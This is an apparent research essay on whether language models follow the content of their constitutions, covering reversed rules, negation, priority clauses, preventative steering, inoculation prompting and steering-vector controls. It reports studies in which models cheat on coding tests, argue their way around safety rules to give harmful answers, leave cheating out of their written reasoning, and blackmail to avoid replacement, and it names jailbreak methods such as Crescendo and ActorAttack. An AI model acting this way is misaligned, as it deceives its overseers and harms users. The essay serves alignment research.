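A constitution contains rules, and often a ranking of those rules and reasons for following them, so an experimenter can change one part without changing the others. This is harder with stories about AI. The main question is whether a model follows the content of its constitution or, as the elicitation view suggests, only responds to being given one.

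### Three opposites of "be honest"

An experimenter who wants to reverse the rule "be honest" could tell the model to lie, tell it that honesty is not a priority, or delete the rule. The ambiguity is partly grammatical. Negating "must" in "you must be honest" gives "you need not be honest", which lifts the duty. Negating "be honest" gives "you must not be honest", which imposes the opposite duty. Deleting the rule gives the model neither instruction and leaves it with whatever habits it already had.

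Suppose a user asks whether an essay is good, and the model judges it to be poor. If the constitution orders the model to lie, a model that follows it will praise the essay. If the constitution says honesty isn't a priority, the model may praise or criticise the essay, depending on its other goals. If the constitution doesn't mention honesty, the model will probably do what it did before. After ordinary assistant training, that may mean offering tactful but truthful criticism. An experimenter who expected lies from all three versions could wrongly conclude from the last two that the model ignores its constitution.

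Lying reliably is also hard, because a model has to know the truth to avoid it. On yes-or-no questions, a model that always lies is as informative as one that never lies, and more informative than one that is careless with the truth, even though the careless model lies less often.

A reversed rule can also conflict with the rest of the constitution. In the constitutions that Khursheed and colleagues wrote, a separate rule against gaming evaluations requires the model to admit when it can't complete a task, so reversing only the honesty rule would leave the model with contradictory instructions. One of their constitutions also justifies honesty by the interests of American users, who lose ground to foreign competitors when their AI misleads them. Reversing the rule but keeping this reason would make the document contradict itself, and reversing both would make it unclear which change mattered.

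### Can models follow a "not"?

The simplest way to reverse a rule is to insert the word "not", but language models still handle negation badly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, 2026) took questions that models had answered correctly and added "not", "never" or a similar expression. For example, a model asked what is *not* the capital of Spain should name a city other than Madrid. The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 40%. Models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

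*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) suggests that models register the word "not", although a person might take it for a typing error in questions as odd as these. Adding a negation shifted the relative scores of two answers in a consistent direction, but often not far enough to change which answer scored higher. An experimenter who records only the model's choice could therefore miss an effect of the reversal.

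Ethical judgements are closer to the language of a constitution. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 23 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed that someone should take a certain action, or that the person should *not* take it. They also used two conditional phrasings. A consistent model that agrees with "should" must disagree with "should not". For each dilemma, they measured how much a model's support for the action varied across the four phrasings, on a scale from 0 (perfectly consistent) to 1. The average was 0.52, and small open models were 2.2 times as inconsistent as commercial ones. OLMo 3 7B scored 1 in all seven fields, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 0 in several, including medicine, law and war. Letting models reason before answering helped only in some cases.

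Neither of these experiments gave the models instructions, and following an instruction may be harder or easier than answering a question. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) treats obeying a prohibition as a separate ability from understanding one, because a model may partly suppress the forbidden output and still produce it. *Tell Robot What Not to Do* (2026) reports that three robot-control models trained only on positive commands succeeded on 1% to 15% of negated commands, and on 69% to 89% after training on negated examples. Training can therefore reduce the weakness, but a model without such training may fail to follow a reversed rule just because it is worded with a "not", so it is safer to describe the opposite conduct in positive terms.

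### Reversing one priority

Some rules have a single clear opposite, and reversing one is about as close as a text can get to multiplying by minus one. If a constitution puts harmlessness before helpfulness, the reverse puts helpfulness first, and reversing it again restores the original. Both versions mention the same two values, so the topic stays the same.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, reversed priorities in this way. Their longest constitution has 26 clauses covering ten values, such as honesty, privacy and autonomy. They put it in the system prompt, reversed one priority clause and left the others unchanged. They wrote each clause in three wordings and used five clause orders so that the results wouldn't depend on one phrasing or position. The clauses also avoid the problem with "not". In a one-sentence version of the same reversal, they told the model either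 to protect people from harm even if the answer is less complete, or to give the fully useful answer even at some risk.

Each user request was the same under both versions. In one request, the user wants instructions for knocking down a wasp nest that night. In another, the user wants a five-star review of a cousin's café they have never visited. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it preserved each of the two competing values. An answer broke the priority clause if it clearly favoured the value that was supposed to come second.

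Che and Wu mainly wanted to know whether a model's activations predict which value it will follow when values conflict. In three Qwen2.5 models, activations at the end of the prompt predicted violations with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.88. A simple classifier based on the prompt's text reached only 0.68 to 0.70.

Che and Wu's evidence on the reversal is indirect and comes from a baseline predictor given only the direction of the priority clause. If a model obeyed both versions equally well, the direction would be useless for prediction and the AUC would be 0.5. It was about 0.7 for the three main pairs of values, so the models broke one version of a clause more often than its reverse. For three other pairs, including honesty against wellbeing, the AUC was above 0.875 in three of the five models. The most likely reason is that these models favoured the same value almost regardless of the clause. Che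 and Wu don't draw this conclusion. They left these pairs out when building their main predictor because the direction of the clause largely determined the outcome.

An AUC of 0.7 doesn't reveal how far the reversal moved the answers, as two invented models show:

| | Favours harmlessness when it comes first | Favours harmlessness when helpfulness comes first | Effect of the reversal | AUC from the clause's direction |
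|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 50% | 35 points | 0.70 |
| Model B | 70% | 70% | 0 points | 0.70 |

The constitution strongly affects Model A's behavior and has no effect on Model B's, yet the baseline predictor does equally well on both. This is because it detects the model's lean towards one value, which remains when the clause is reversed.

Even without a priority clause, Qwen2.5-7B strongly favored some values over others. Its answers scored about 72 points higher for autonomy than for privacy, and 50 points higher for helpfulness than for honesty. Harmlessness and helpfulness were nearly level. A clause that puts autonomy before privacy can therefore change the answers very little, while the reverse clause could change them a lot. Even a model that followed both clauses would show a one-sided effect.

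Che and Wu also changed the trade-offs by steering Qwen2.5-7B. They computed a direction for each pair of values and pushed the activations both ways along it. The gap between the judge's scores under the two signs averaged 59 points, compared with 3 for random directions. But the directions were not very specific, since steering one conflict with the direction from another still produced a gap of more than 10 points in 86% of cases. The model seems to treat many of these conflicts as a single trade-off between protecting people and doing what the user wants. Reversing the clause on privacy and autonomy might therefore change how cautious the model is in general, not just how it ranks those two values. An experimenter could check this by reversing one clause and testing the conflicts that the other clauses cover.

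Reversals of a whole constitution are rarer. In *Reverse Constitutional AI*, Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that training on an inverted constitution made a small model more toxic, but they did not train a version on the original constitution for comparison.

### The same preferences for different reasons

It is hard to reverse the reason for a rule while keeping the rule, because the opposite of a good reason to follow it is usually a reason to break it. Replacing the reason with a different one avoids this problem. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) wrote two constitutions with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other by a liking for American things.

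One copy of Llama 3.1 8B was trained on documents about the first constitution, and another on documents about the second. Both copies were then trained on the same chat transcripts, which expressed the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in fields such as art, transport and fashion, while the second endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The results held across four training runs.

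Since the transcripts were identical, the difference must come from the documents. Salience might explain part of it, because a model that has just read a great deal about America could mention America more often, but it doesn't explain why the second model took America's side. Models trained on the documents but not on the cheese transcripts showed weaker preferences, which suggests that the reason and the examples both contributed. The experiment is a toy, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but it shows that a stated reason can determine how a model generalises when its training examples fit several reasons equally well.

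The next experiment tested the effect of giving reasons for safety rules, using three constitutions that share five core rules. The first contains only the rules. The second adds the values and motives behind each rule. The third instead splits each rule into many subrules, and is as long as the second. The third is a useful control because adding reasons also makes a document longer and repeats its themes. The three models, one for each constitution, were trained on the same number of tokens.

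Both additions reduced harmful behaviour in tests where a model working as an email agent could do something unethical to avoid replacement. The clearest difference concerned what Li and colleagues call *policy misuse*, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action:

| Constitution | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
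| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

In Qwen2.5, subrules produced an 8-point reduction, compared with 18 points for reasons. Some of the benefit of reasons may therefore come from elaborating on the rules in any way. The other 10 points are better evidence that the reasons themselves matter, although the subrules also had content of their own.

### Rewards that oppose the constitution

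Teaching a model the reasons for its rules might also make the rules harder to train away. Khursheed and colleagues tested this by training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules, then rewarding each resulting model for breaking its constitution. The first constitution gives no reasons, the second says that the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and the third derives the other rules from loyalty to America. The models learned the reasons they were given. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America.

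The team then used reinforcement learning to train the models to answer harmful requests, but only those rewritten as maths problems. In 60 steps, the share of new requests of this kind that gpt-oss-20b answered harmfully rose from 8% to 82% without any constitutional training. The models with constitutions had reached 60% by then and roughly caught up after 120 steps. When the team kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%.

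Constitutional training therefore slowed the damage, but the rule against harm doesn't seem to be responsible. Khursheed and colleagues trained another model on the constitution without reasons, deleting only its section on harm, and the damage slowed about as much. The four remaining rules may have helped, or the extra training may have made the model slower to change for reasons unrelated to any rule. Anyone who had compared only the full constitution with no constitution would probably have credited the rule against harm.

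The reasons made no consistent difference either. All three models ended up about equally harmful. The model whose constitution simply assigns the rules did better in one variant of the experiment, but not in the others.

The models still used the content of their constitution, but they used it to argue their way around the rules. In 92% of their harmful answers, the written reasoning argued that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b after the same rewards. One model decided that its rule against serious harm allowed advice on using stolen credit cards because nobody would be physically hurt. The model with reasons based on American interests argued around its rules about as often as the others.

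This seems to conflict with the drop in policy misuse that Li and colleagues found, but only Khursheed and colleagues' training rewarded misuse. Reasons may help a model apply its rules to new situations but not stop it from breaking them when training strongly rewards that. The quality of the reasons may matter too. The need for foreign customers to trust American AI is a strained reason to oppose harm, and a reason more directly about the harm might work better. Khursheed and colleagues also used one fairly small model and trained it once on each constitution, so they could easily have missed a modest difference.

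The results were similar when training rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The original model's cheating rate on one test rose from 3% to 38%, and models with constitutions learned to cheat as well. Mixing in questions about the constitution, with rewards for good answers, didn't reduce the cheating. But the effects of their earlier training lasted better where the new reward didn't directly oppose it. On short written tasks unlike the coding ones, the models with constitutions still cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b.

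Khursheed and colleagues also describe an experiment closer to a full sign-flip test, in which Colognese and Ward gave models a pro-cheating, neutral or anti-cheating character and then trained them with rewards for cheating. The anti-cheating models that learned to cheat made more excuses and more often left the cheating out of their written reasoning. The sign of the character therefore affected how the models cheated and how easy the cheating was to spot.

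### A handbook without values

A more drastic test than deleting one rule is to remove all of a constitution's values but keep its form. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) compared Anthropic's constitution with a handbook on "careful work" that Claude wrote for the comparison. The handbook has a similar structure and tone, with sections such as "Mistakes and spoiled work", but it does not discuss ethics, honesty, harm or AI.

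From each document, Claude produced about 18,000 stories and advice conversations, or 45 million tokens. The constitutional stories show AI characters with the outlook that the constitution describes, while the others show them working carefully on ordinary tasks. Lowet and Kurzeja trained separate low-rank adapters on the two sets, using a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. Neither set contained any jailbreaks. The table shows roughly how often various jailbreaks then succeeded, averaged over three training runs:

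| Jailbreak | No adapter | Handbook | Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request rephrased in the past tense | 35% | 14% | 5% |
| Request hidden in a coding task | 25% | 34% | 2% |
| Request nested in a harmless-looking task | 24% | 46% | 2% |
| Fixed prompts that tell the model to invert its refusals | 56% | 96% | 3% |
| Another model repeatedly refines the prompt | 44% | 99% | 19% |
| Gradual escalation over several turns (Crescendo) | 99% | 98% | 89% |
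| Approach through related people or things (ActorAttack) | 95% | 89% | 77% |

The constitution improved the model's defences against every attack, while the handbook badly weakened them against four of the seven. The weakening fits earlier findings that even harmless training can make a model less safe. Comparing the constitution only with the untrained model can therefore overstate or understate the effect of its content. Against the past-tense attack, the handbook produced a 21-point improvement, compared with the constitution's 30. Against the fixed prompts, the constitution's content offset a loss from training as well as producing a gain, so its advantage was 93 points over the handbook but 53 over the untrained model.

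Lowet and Kurzeja considered whether the handbook had taught the model the opposite of refusal. If so, subtracting the handbook adapter should have strengthened the defences. Instead, subtracting it weakened them, as adding it had, which is a same-direction effect. A second type of intervention, a steering vector whose strength varies with the text, gave similar results. Its directions for the handbook were unrelated to the refusal direction. Both adding and subtracting what the model had learned from the handbook seem to have disrupted its existing safety training.

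Subtracting the handbook adapter from the constitutional one gave the best protection against long conversations. Attack success fell to about 75% for Crescendo and 59% for ActorAttack. The subtraction is meant to remove the style and format that both sets of documents share and leave the values. But the effects on behaviour aren't additive. The constitution lowered ActorAttack's success by 18 points and the handbook lowered it by 6, so the subtraction should have lowered it by 12 points, but it lowered it by 36.

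Part of the protection came from refusing more. The combined adapters raised refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points, about as much as steering with the refusal direction did. Yet in long conversations, the combined low-rank adapters protected better than steering with the refusal direction did at the same rate of unnecessary refusals. General reluctance to answer is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect.

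The handbook is a strong control for the form of the documents, but it removes the subject of ethics along with the constitution's views on it. The generator also excluded conflicts between people from the handbook's scenarios, many of which concern hobbies and household tasks. Someone who holds the elicitation view could say that any discussion of AI and ethics would have worked as well as the constitution. Training on a constitution that covers the same subjects but gives different answers would test that. The amount of training also differed, because Lowet and Kurzeja decided when to stop by checking progress on constitutional documents, and all the handbook runs stopped early.

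An older result suggests that a constitution can still work without most of its detail. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Kundu and colleagues trained models on a single principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity. These models were fairly well aligned, although more specific principles gave better control over the behaviours they covered. One vague sentence can hardly teach a model ethics, so much of its effect must have come from what the model already knew.

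In a study of constitutional midtraining reported in July 2026, researchers trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about the values in Anthropic's constitution. They varied whether the most central values came first and whether the documents included explicit reasoning. In a staged test, the constitutional models blackmailed people about 18 percentage points less often than a control without the documents, and the gap survived two later rounds of training. Order and reasoning made little lasting difference, so the researchers concluded that the presence of constitutional content matters more than its structure. Because every constitutional version taught the same values, this conclusion only compares the presence of content with its order and format, and the experiment doesn't show what effect reversed values would have had.

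The effect of a constitution also depends on whether the model is prompted with it or trained on it. Lowet and Kurzeja put a summary of Anthropic's constitution in the system prompt and found no significant improvement on a broad set of misalignment tests where the adapters helped. Prompts did protect against several jailbreaks, but the protection faded when thousands of tokens of unrelated text came between the prompt and the attack. *Side Effects of Character Training* also reports that prompting and training on a constitution can have different effects. A reversed clause that has no effect in a prompt might therefore still have one in training.

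### Topic, rules, priorities or reasons

The best evidence that models follow specific rules comes from rules they would rarely have followed otherwise. Before training, gpt-oss-20b rarely chose the cheeses that Khursheed and colleagues' constitutions favour, or American companies over foreign ones. After training, it almost always did. Merely having a constitution, whatever it says, can't explain a preference for Colby over Stilton. Safety rules are harder to test because models already partly follow them. In the one experiment that deleted such a rule, the model resisted bad rewards about as well without it.

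The reasons a constitution gives matter when training examples can be interpreted in several ways, as the two cheese constitutions show, and they probably reduce the misuse of rules. Nobody has shown that giving reasons makes a model harder to corrupt. A constitution's subject clearly matters, since documents about careful work didn't have the same effect as documents about values. It is still uncertain how much of the effect of the documents about values depends on the positions they take.

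The evidence on priorities is the least direct, even though they are the easiest part of a constitution to reverse cleanly. So far, models often seem to keep their existing leanings after the reversal. Che and Wu's design already includes the original clause, its reverse and a prompt with neither, so average scores for each value under those three conditions would show how far a model follows the priority order it is given.

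## When the expected sign reverses between training and use

The natural prediction so far, that opposite content produces opposite behaviour, can fail even when the content matters a great deal. Torop and colleagues found that some vectors act against their label whenever researchers add them, but two training methods reverse the sign more systematically. In both, developers push a model towards a bad behaviour during training, then remove the push, and the resulting model shows less of that behaviour. One method pushes with a steering vector and the other with an instruction.

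### Adding a bad trait during training

In July 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors*, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy, hallucination or "evil". They are computed with the usual averaging method from answers written under a prompt that asks for the trait and a prompt that asks for its opposite. In *preventative steering*, developers add such a vector throughout fine-tuning and leave it out when the model is in use.

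The proposed explanation is that the vector supplies a shift that training would otherwise make by changing the weights. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary model scores 1 on some trait and the training answers score 9. Without the vector, training has to raise the model's score by 8. If the vector already adds 8, training has nothing left to change, and the model returns to 1 when the vector is removed. If the vector adds 5, training adds the other 3, and the model scores 4 after removal. If the vector adds 10, training lowers the score by 2 to correct the excess, and the model scores −1 after removal, which is less of the trait than it had at the start.

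On this account, the expected sign depends on the stage:

| | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| While the model is in use | More of the trait | Less of the trait |
| During training, then removed | Less of the trait | More of the trait |

*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using training answers that recommend manipulation and cruelty. An AI judge scored the resulting models for "evil" from 0 to 100. After ordinary fine-tuning on the most extreme answers, the model scored 91.7. Adding the evil vector during training reduced the score to 33.3. Neither a random vector of the same length nor a sycophancy vector helped much, so the protection depended on the vector's content. Preventative steering also worked for five other traits, including pirate speech, and against evil in three other models.

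In the invented example, the final score is always 9 minus whatever the vector adds, wherever the model starts. If real training works the same way, the method should also remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues tested this by training a model they had already made evil on the same answers again. Its final score was 61 points lower with the vector than without it. Across different strengths, the vector removed between 8.9 and 88.4 points, and each strength removed about as much from the evil model as it prevented in a fresh one.

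Without the vector, training on the evil answers pushed the model's activations further towards evil, and adding the vector reversed this push. Forcing the sign of the push changed how much of the trait the model acquired, in the predicted direction. But deleting the push along the evil vector weakened the protection but didn't remove it, so the simple arithmetic doesn't fully explain the effect.

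### What preventative steering costs

Preventative steering can damage a model's abilities less than subtracting the vector later. In *follow up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Andy Arditi taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 new facts, which also made it hallucinate more. Both methods brought hallucination back to its original level. The model answered 79% of questions about the new facts correctly with preventative steering and 37% with subtraction, compared with 93% without steering. Subtraction also lowered its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while preventative steering did not.

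An exam score can miss other side effects. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters and checked whether the model still learned the harmless habit of writing in capitals. It used capitals 99.4% of the time after ordinary training and 50.8% after training with the vector. Stronger steering blocked nearly all of the evil, but also the capitals. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found that the evil vector could stop a model from learning a task at all in reinforcement learning. One plausible reason is that the model has to write its own training answers while the vector disturbs it.

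The vector may also affect something its label doesn't mention. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, trained three models to hallucinate while adding the hallucination vector. At the highest strength, all three still hallucinated in at least 70% of tests. But in Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. The hallucination training seems to have made the model less likely to refuse, and the vector mostly counteracted that. With the sycophancy vector, the effects on safety were small and differed in direction across benchmarks. Each result comes from a single training run. Tang and colleagues also steered only one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered all of them. This difference may explain why the trait itself fell so little.

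### Asking for the bad behaviour

*Inoculation prompting* uses an instruction in place of the vector. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the model later answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. They also trained models on insecure code, which normally causes emergent misalignment. Telling the models during training that they were malicious, evil assistants greatly reduced the misalignment afterwards.

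Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general tendencies. An invented example shows what this implies for different wordings. Suppose training continues until the model cheats 95% of the time under its instruction, and the whole shift in log-odds carries over to prompts without one:

| Instruction during training | Cheating under it, before training | Shift needed to reach 95% | Cheating afterwards, without it |
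|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids cheating | 1% | 7.5 | 99% |
| None | 5% | 5.9 | 95% |
| Requests cheating | 90% | 0.7 | 10% |

Prohibiting cheating during training should do more harm than giving no instruction, because the model has to learn to cheat despite being told not to. In real training, some of the change in behavior will stay tied to the instruction, so the differences should be less extreme.

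The rival explanation is that the instruction only serves as a cue. The model learns to misbehave when the cue is present, and behaves normally without it. Any distinctive text could then protect the model, whatever it said. These are the two explanations' predictions for bad behaviour after training, compared with training without an instruction:

| Instruction during training | If it makes the behaviour unsurprising | If it is only a cue |
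|---|---|---|
| Requests the behaviour | Less | Less |
| Is irrelevant | No change | Less |
| Forbids the behaviour | More | Less |

Testing an irrelevant instruction can distinguish the explanations in a way that a successful request can't. Tan and colleagues wrote two similar prompts about a model that writes code for users. One adds that the code often contains a subtle error, and the other adds that users often ask for code. Only the first reduced misalignment. In another experiment, they taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then limited how much the model learned to speak Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters was less effective, so the method doesn't always work.

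Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested supervised training that taught cheating on code, sycophancy, toxic replies and a misleading shortcut for rating restaurant reviews. Irrelevant instructions, such as avoiding the language C#, worked much worse than requests for the bad behaviour. Instructions that drew out more of the behaviour before training also tended to protect better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 where the starting model could follow them. In the sycophancy experiment, most requests to praise the user reduced the model's praise but didn't stop it from agreeing with wrong answers. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

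Cues also seem to explain part of the effect. Grant and colleagues found that one fixed instruction protected much better than instructions drawn at random from a set of three. Training for sycophancy produced a score of 94.1 without protection, 41.1 with instructions drawn from the set, and 5.6 on average with a single fixed instruction. All the instructions asked for sycophancy, but a fixed one is easier to learn as a cue. When the single instruction was random or neutral, models still learned at least 95% as much evil as they otherwise would have, so a fixed cue was not enough without the right meaning.

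### Replications in reinforcement learning

In supervised training, the bad answers stay the same whatever the instruction says, but in reinforcement learning the model writes the answers, so a prohibition could work by preventing the bad behaviour. If the model cheats anyway and is rewarded for it, the surprise explanation still predicts that the prohibition will make the damage spread further. Experimenters therefore have to record how often the model cheated during training as well as how it behaved later.

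In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied inoculation to reinforcement learning, using instructions that presented cheating as acceptable. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut the resulting emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and that Anthropic began to use the method in training Claude. The aim was to stop cheating from leading to broader misconduct, even if the model still learned to cheat.

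Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the result with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became broadly misaligned, but those trained with an inoculating instruction scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. They then tried to convey the same message with about 56,000 synthetic documents, which presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even in debates. After reinforcement learning, however, the document-trained models were more misaligned than models with no protection, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs for the former and 0.25 to 0.36 for the latter.

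The same message had opposite effects in a prompt and in training documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the link between cheating and misalignment that the model had learned in pretraining. In a control experiment, they trained models on documents that linked cheating to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. These models acquired that preference when they learned to cheat. Documents may therefore be better at creating an association than at breaking one.

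Other replications are mixed. Jose and Stastny cite an earlier attempt by UK AI Security Institute researchers that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in reinforcement learning. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites another study that found only partial protection. In supervised training, Kaczér and colleagues found that inoculation prevented emergent misalignment well in a 32-billion-parameter model but less well in a 7-billion-parameter one.

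### When the opposite instruction brings the behaviour back

Inoculation can leave the bad behaviour in place for prompts that resemble the training instruction. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculating text and almost never without it. A developer who tested the models only without that text could conclude that they had never learned to cheat.

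An instruction with the opposite meaning can also trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests. They then trained ten models with the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time when tested without an instruction. Restoring the instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. But "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also led models to give the name Hitler at substantial rates, which varied widely between models. Similarly, Tan and colleagues found that some misalignment returned when they told models inoculated against insecure code "You write secure code".

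Reversing the instruction after training can shift behaviour in the same direction as the original, even though the instruction's meaning mattered during training. A sentence and its negation share a topic and most of their words, and models often handle "not" badly. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produced activations closer to those of the training context, and that similarity in activations predicted this better than similarity in wording. O'Brien and colleagues also found that sentences containing their special marker often still triggered misaligned behaviour when negated.

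The problem varies with the training data. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers, written under the instruction, Dubiński and colleagues saw no misalignment under the opposite instruction, though the original instruction still triggered it in 11.6% of answers. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports three misaligned answers out of 721 under harmless prompts, consistent with the low rate in the original study.

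Africa and Holmes tried to remove the trigger by replacing the English instruction with a new token that users can't type. They trained the token to stand for the bad behaviour and deleted it before testing. When they used ordinary English instructions, typing the instruction brought back misalignment in 12% to 32% of answers on their main tasks, compared with at most 8% when they used the new token. The method failed against sycophancy and harassment.

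### Predicting the sign at each stage

When the sign can change between stages, researchers should write down in advance how they think the intervention works and which sign that implies at each stage. For an inoculating instruction, they would predict behaviour during training, behaviour afterwards without the instruction, and behaviour when someone restores or reverses it. Someone who expected the evil vector to make Grant and colleagues' models more evil would have been wrong about the sign, but right that the vector represented evil. The result refutes the assumption that a model keeps whatever developers add during training.

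The failure of Jose and Stastny's documents is harder to explain. The same message worked in a prompt and the model appeared to believe it, so there was reason to expect protection. The belief may have been shallow, or a belief in the weights may not affect later training the way an instruction does. Questioning the model couldn't show which explanation was right, because its answers already matched those of a sincere believer.

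The opposite risk is inventing a mechanism afterwards to explain away any surprising sign. For example, OpenAI's misaligned documents produced better behaviour than the aligned ones on one chat benchmark. Inoculation could explain this, but that explanation would also need to predict some other result. The vector account did so when it implied that preventative steering would remove evil from a model that was already evil.

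## Controls that separate content from disturbance

If flipping a vector's sign reverses its effect, that is weak evidence that the effect depends on content when meaningless vectors reverse too, as most do at low strengths. If both signs move a behaviour in the same direction, the sign flip can't identify the cause either. Matched controls help with both problems. Each control keeps some features of the intervention but removes its content, so it can only rule out explanations based on the features it keeps.

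| Control | What it keeps | What it rules out if it has little effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal length | The size of the push | Any push of this size would do the same |
| Vector from shuffled labels | The examples and the averaging | The extraction procedure produces the effect whatever the labels |
| Random vector matched on disruption | The change in unrelated outputs | General disruption causes the effect |
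| Neutral text of the same form | Format, length and register | Any text of this kind would do the same |

### Three controls for the same vectors

Raj's November 2026 study of CAA used all three vector controls. Raj first fixed 109 combinations of model, behaviour, sign and strength, then compared each with 20 control vectors of each kind. The learned vectors gained an average of 12.4 percentage points. The last column shows how often the learned vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its 20 controls, which is close to beating all of them.

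| Control | Average gain of the controls | Learned vector clearly ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Equal length | 0.1 points | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | 0.1 points | 72.5% |
| Matched on disruption | 0.3 points | 84% |

These averages could hide a consistent disturbance, because Raj counts a change in the intended direction as a gain and a change in the opposite direction as a loss. If every random push lowered refusal by 5 points, the combinations meant to lower refusal would show a gain of 5 and those meant to raise it a loss of 5, so the average could be zero.

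This helps reconcile Raj's result with *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025), which *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* cites. Korznikov and colleagues found that steering in random directions can weaken a model's safety behaviour. A model that already refuses nearly every harmful request has almost no room to improve, so any disturbance that changes its answers will mostly make them worse. Raj also chose strengths that kept the loss of general ability small, and scored a choice between two answers instead of compliance with harmful requests. A claim that a particular vector makes a model unsafe therefore needs evidence that random vectors do less damage.

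Some losses of safety depend on the steering vector's direction. In their study of steering and jailbreaks, Li and colleagues steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards self-awareness, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 4% to 42%. Subtracting their vectors usually had the opposite effect to adding them, which general damage to the model wouldn't explain.

### Equal length, unequal disruption

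Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because its later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. A random vector might look harmless only because it hardly affects those layers. For a fairer comparison, researchers can match vectors on *KL divergence*, which measures how far steering shifts the model's next-word probabilities.

Raj measured the divergence on 48 prompts about other behaviours and adjusted each random vector's strength until its divergence was within 10% of the learned vector's. At small strengths, divergence grows with the square of the strength, so a random vector that causes a quarter of the learned vector's divergence needs twice the strength to match it.

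Raj adapted the method from *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026), which tested a vector meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. The score measures how strongly the model prefers the truthful answer to the sycophantic one. Adding the vector raised the score by 4.23 and subtracting it lowered the score by 3.90, so the sign-dependent part is 4.07 and the sign-independent part is 0.17.

They also tested 320 random vectors with the same divergence. None had as large an effect as the learned vector, but the random vectors raised the score by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the learned vector's effect. A random vector is as likely to point one way as the other, so the sign-dependent effects should cancel in a large sample, and the 1.12 comes from disturbance alone.

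Subtracting the random vectors' 1.12 from 4.23 is not a reliable way to isolate the effect of the learned vector's content. If the learned vector caused that much disturbance under both signs, its sign-independent part should also be about 1.12, unless something else cancelled it, but it is only 0.17. The sign flip is a better guide to how much disturbance this particular vector causes, because random vectors only show the effect of a typical disturbance of this size.

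### What shuffling leaves behind

Shuffled vectors can fail as a control, although they seem like the best one because they keep everything except the link between answers and labels. In the extreme case, the difference between the positive and negative answer is exactly the same in every pair. Randomly swapping the answers in some pairs and then averaging gives a shorter copy of the original vector or its negative, or zero if the swaps balance exactly. Researchers normally rescale the result to the original's length, which turns any nonzero result back into the original vector or its negative.

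Real pairs differ more than this, but the problem remains. Let *d*ᵢ be the difference in pair *i* and *u* the direction of the average difference. Luo and colleagues show that the cosine similarity between shuffled vectors and the original has a standard deviation of about

*A* = (root mean square of *d*ᵢ·*u*) / (root mean square of |*d*ᵢ|)

The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more examples doesn't improve the controls. *A* gets closer to 1 as the pairs become more consistent, which makes the controls worse for cleaner vectors.

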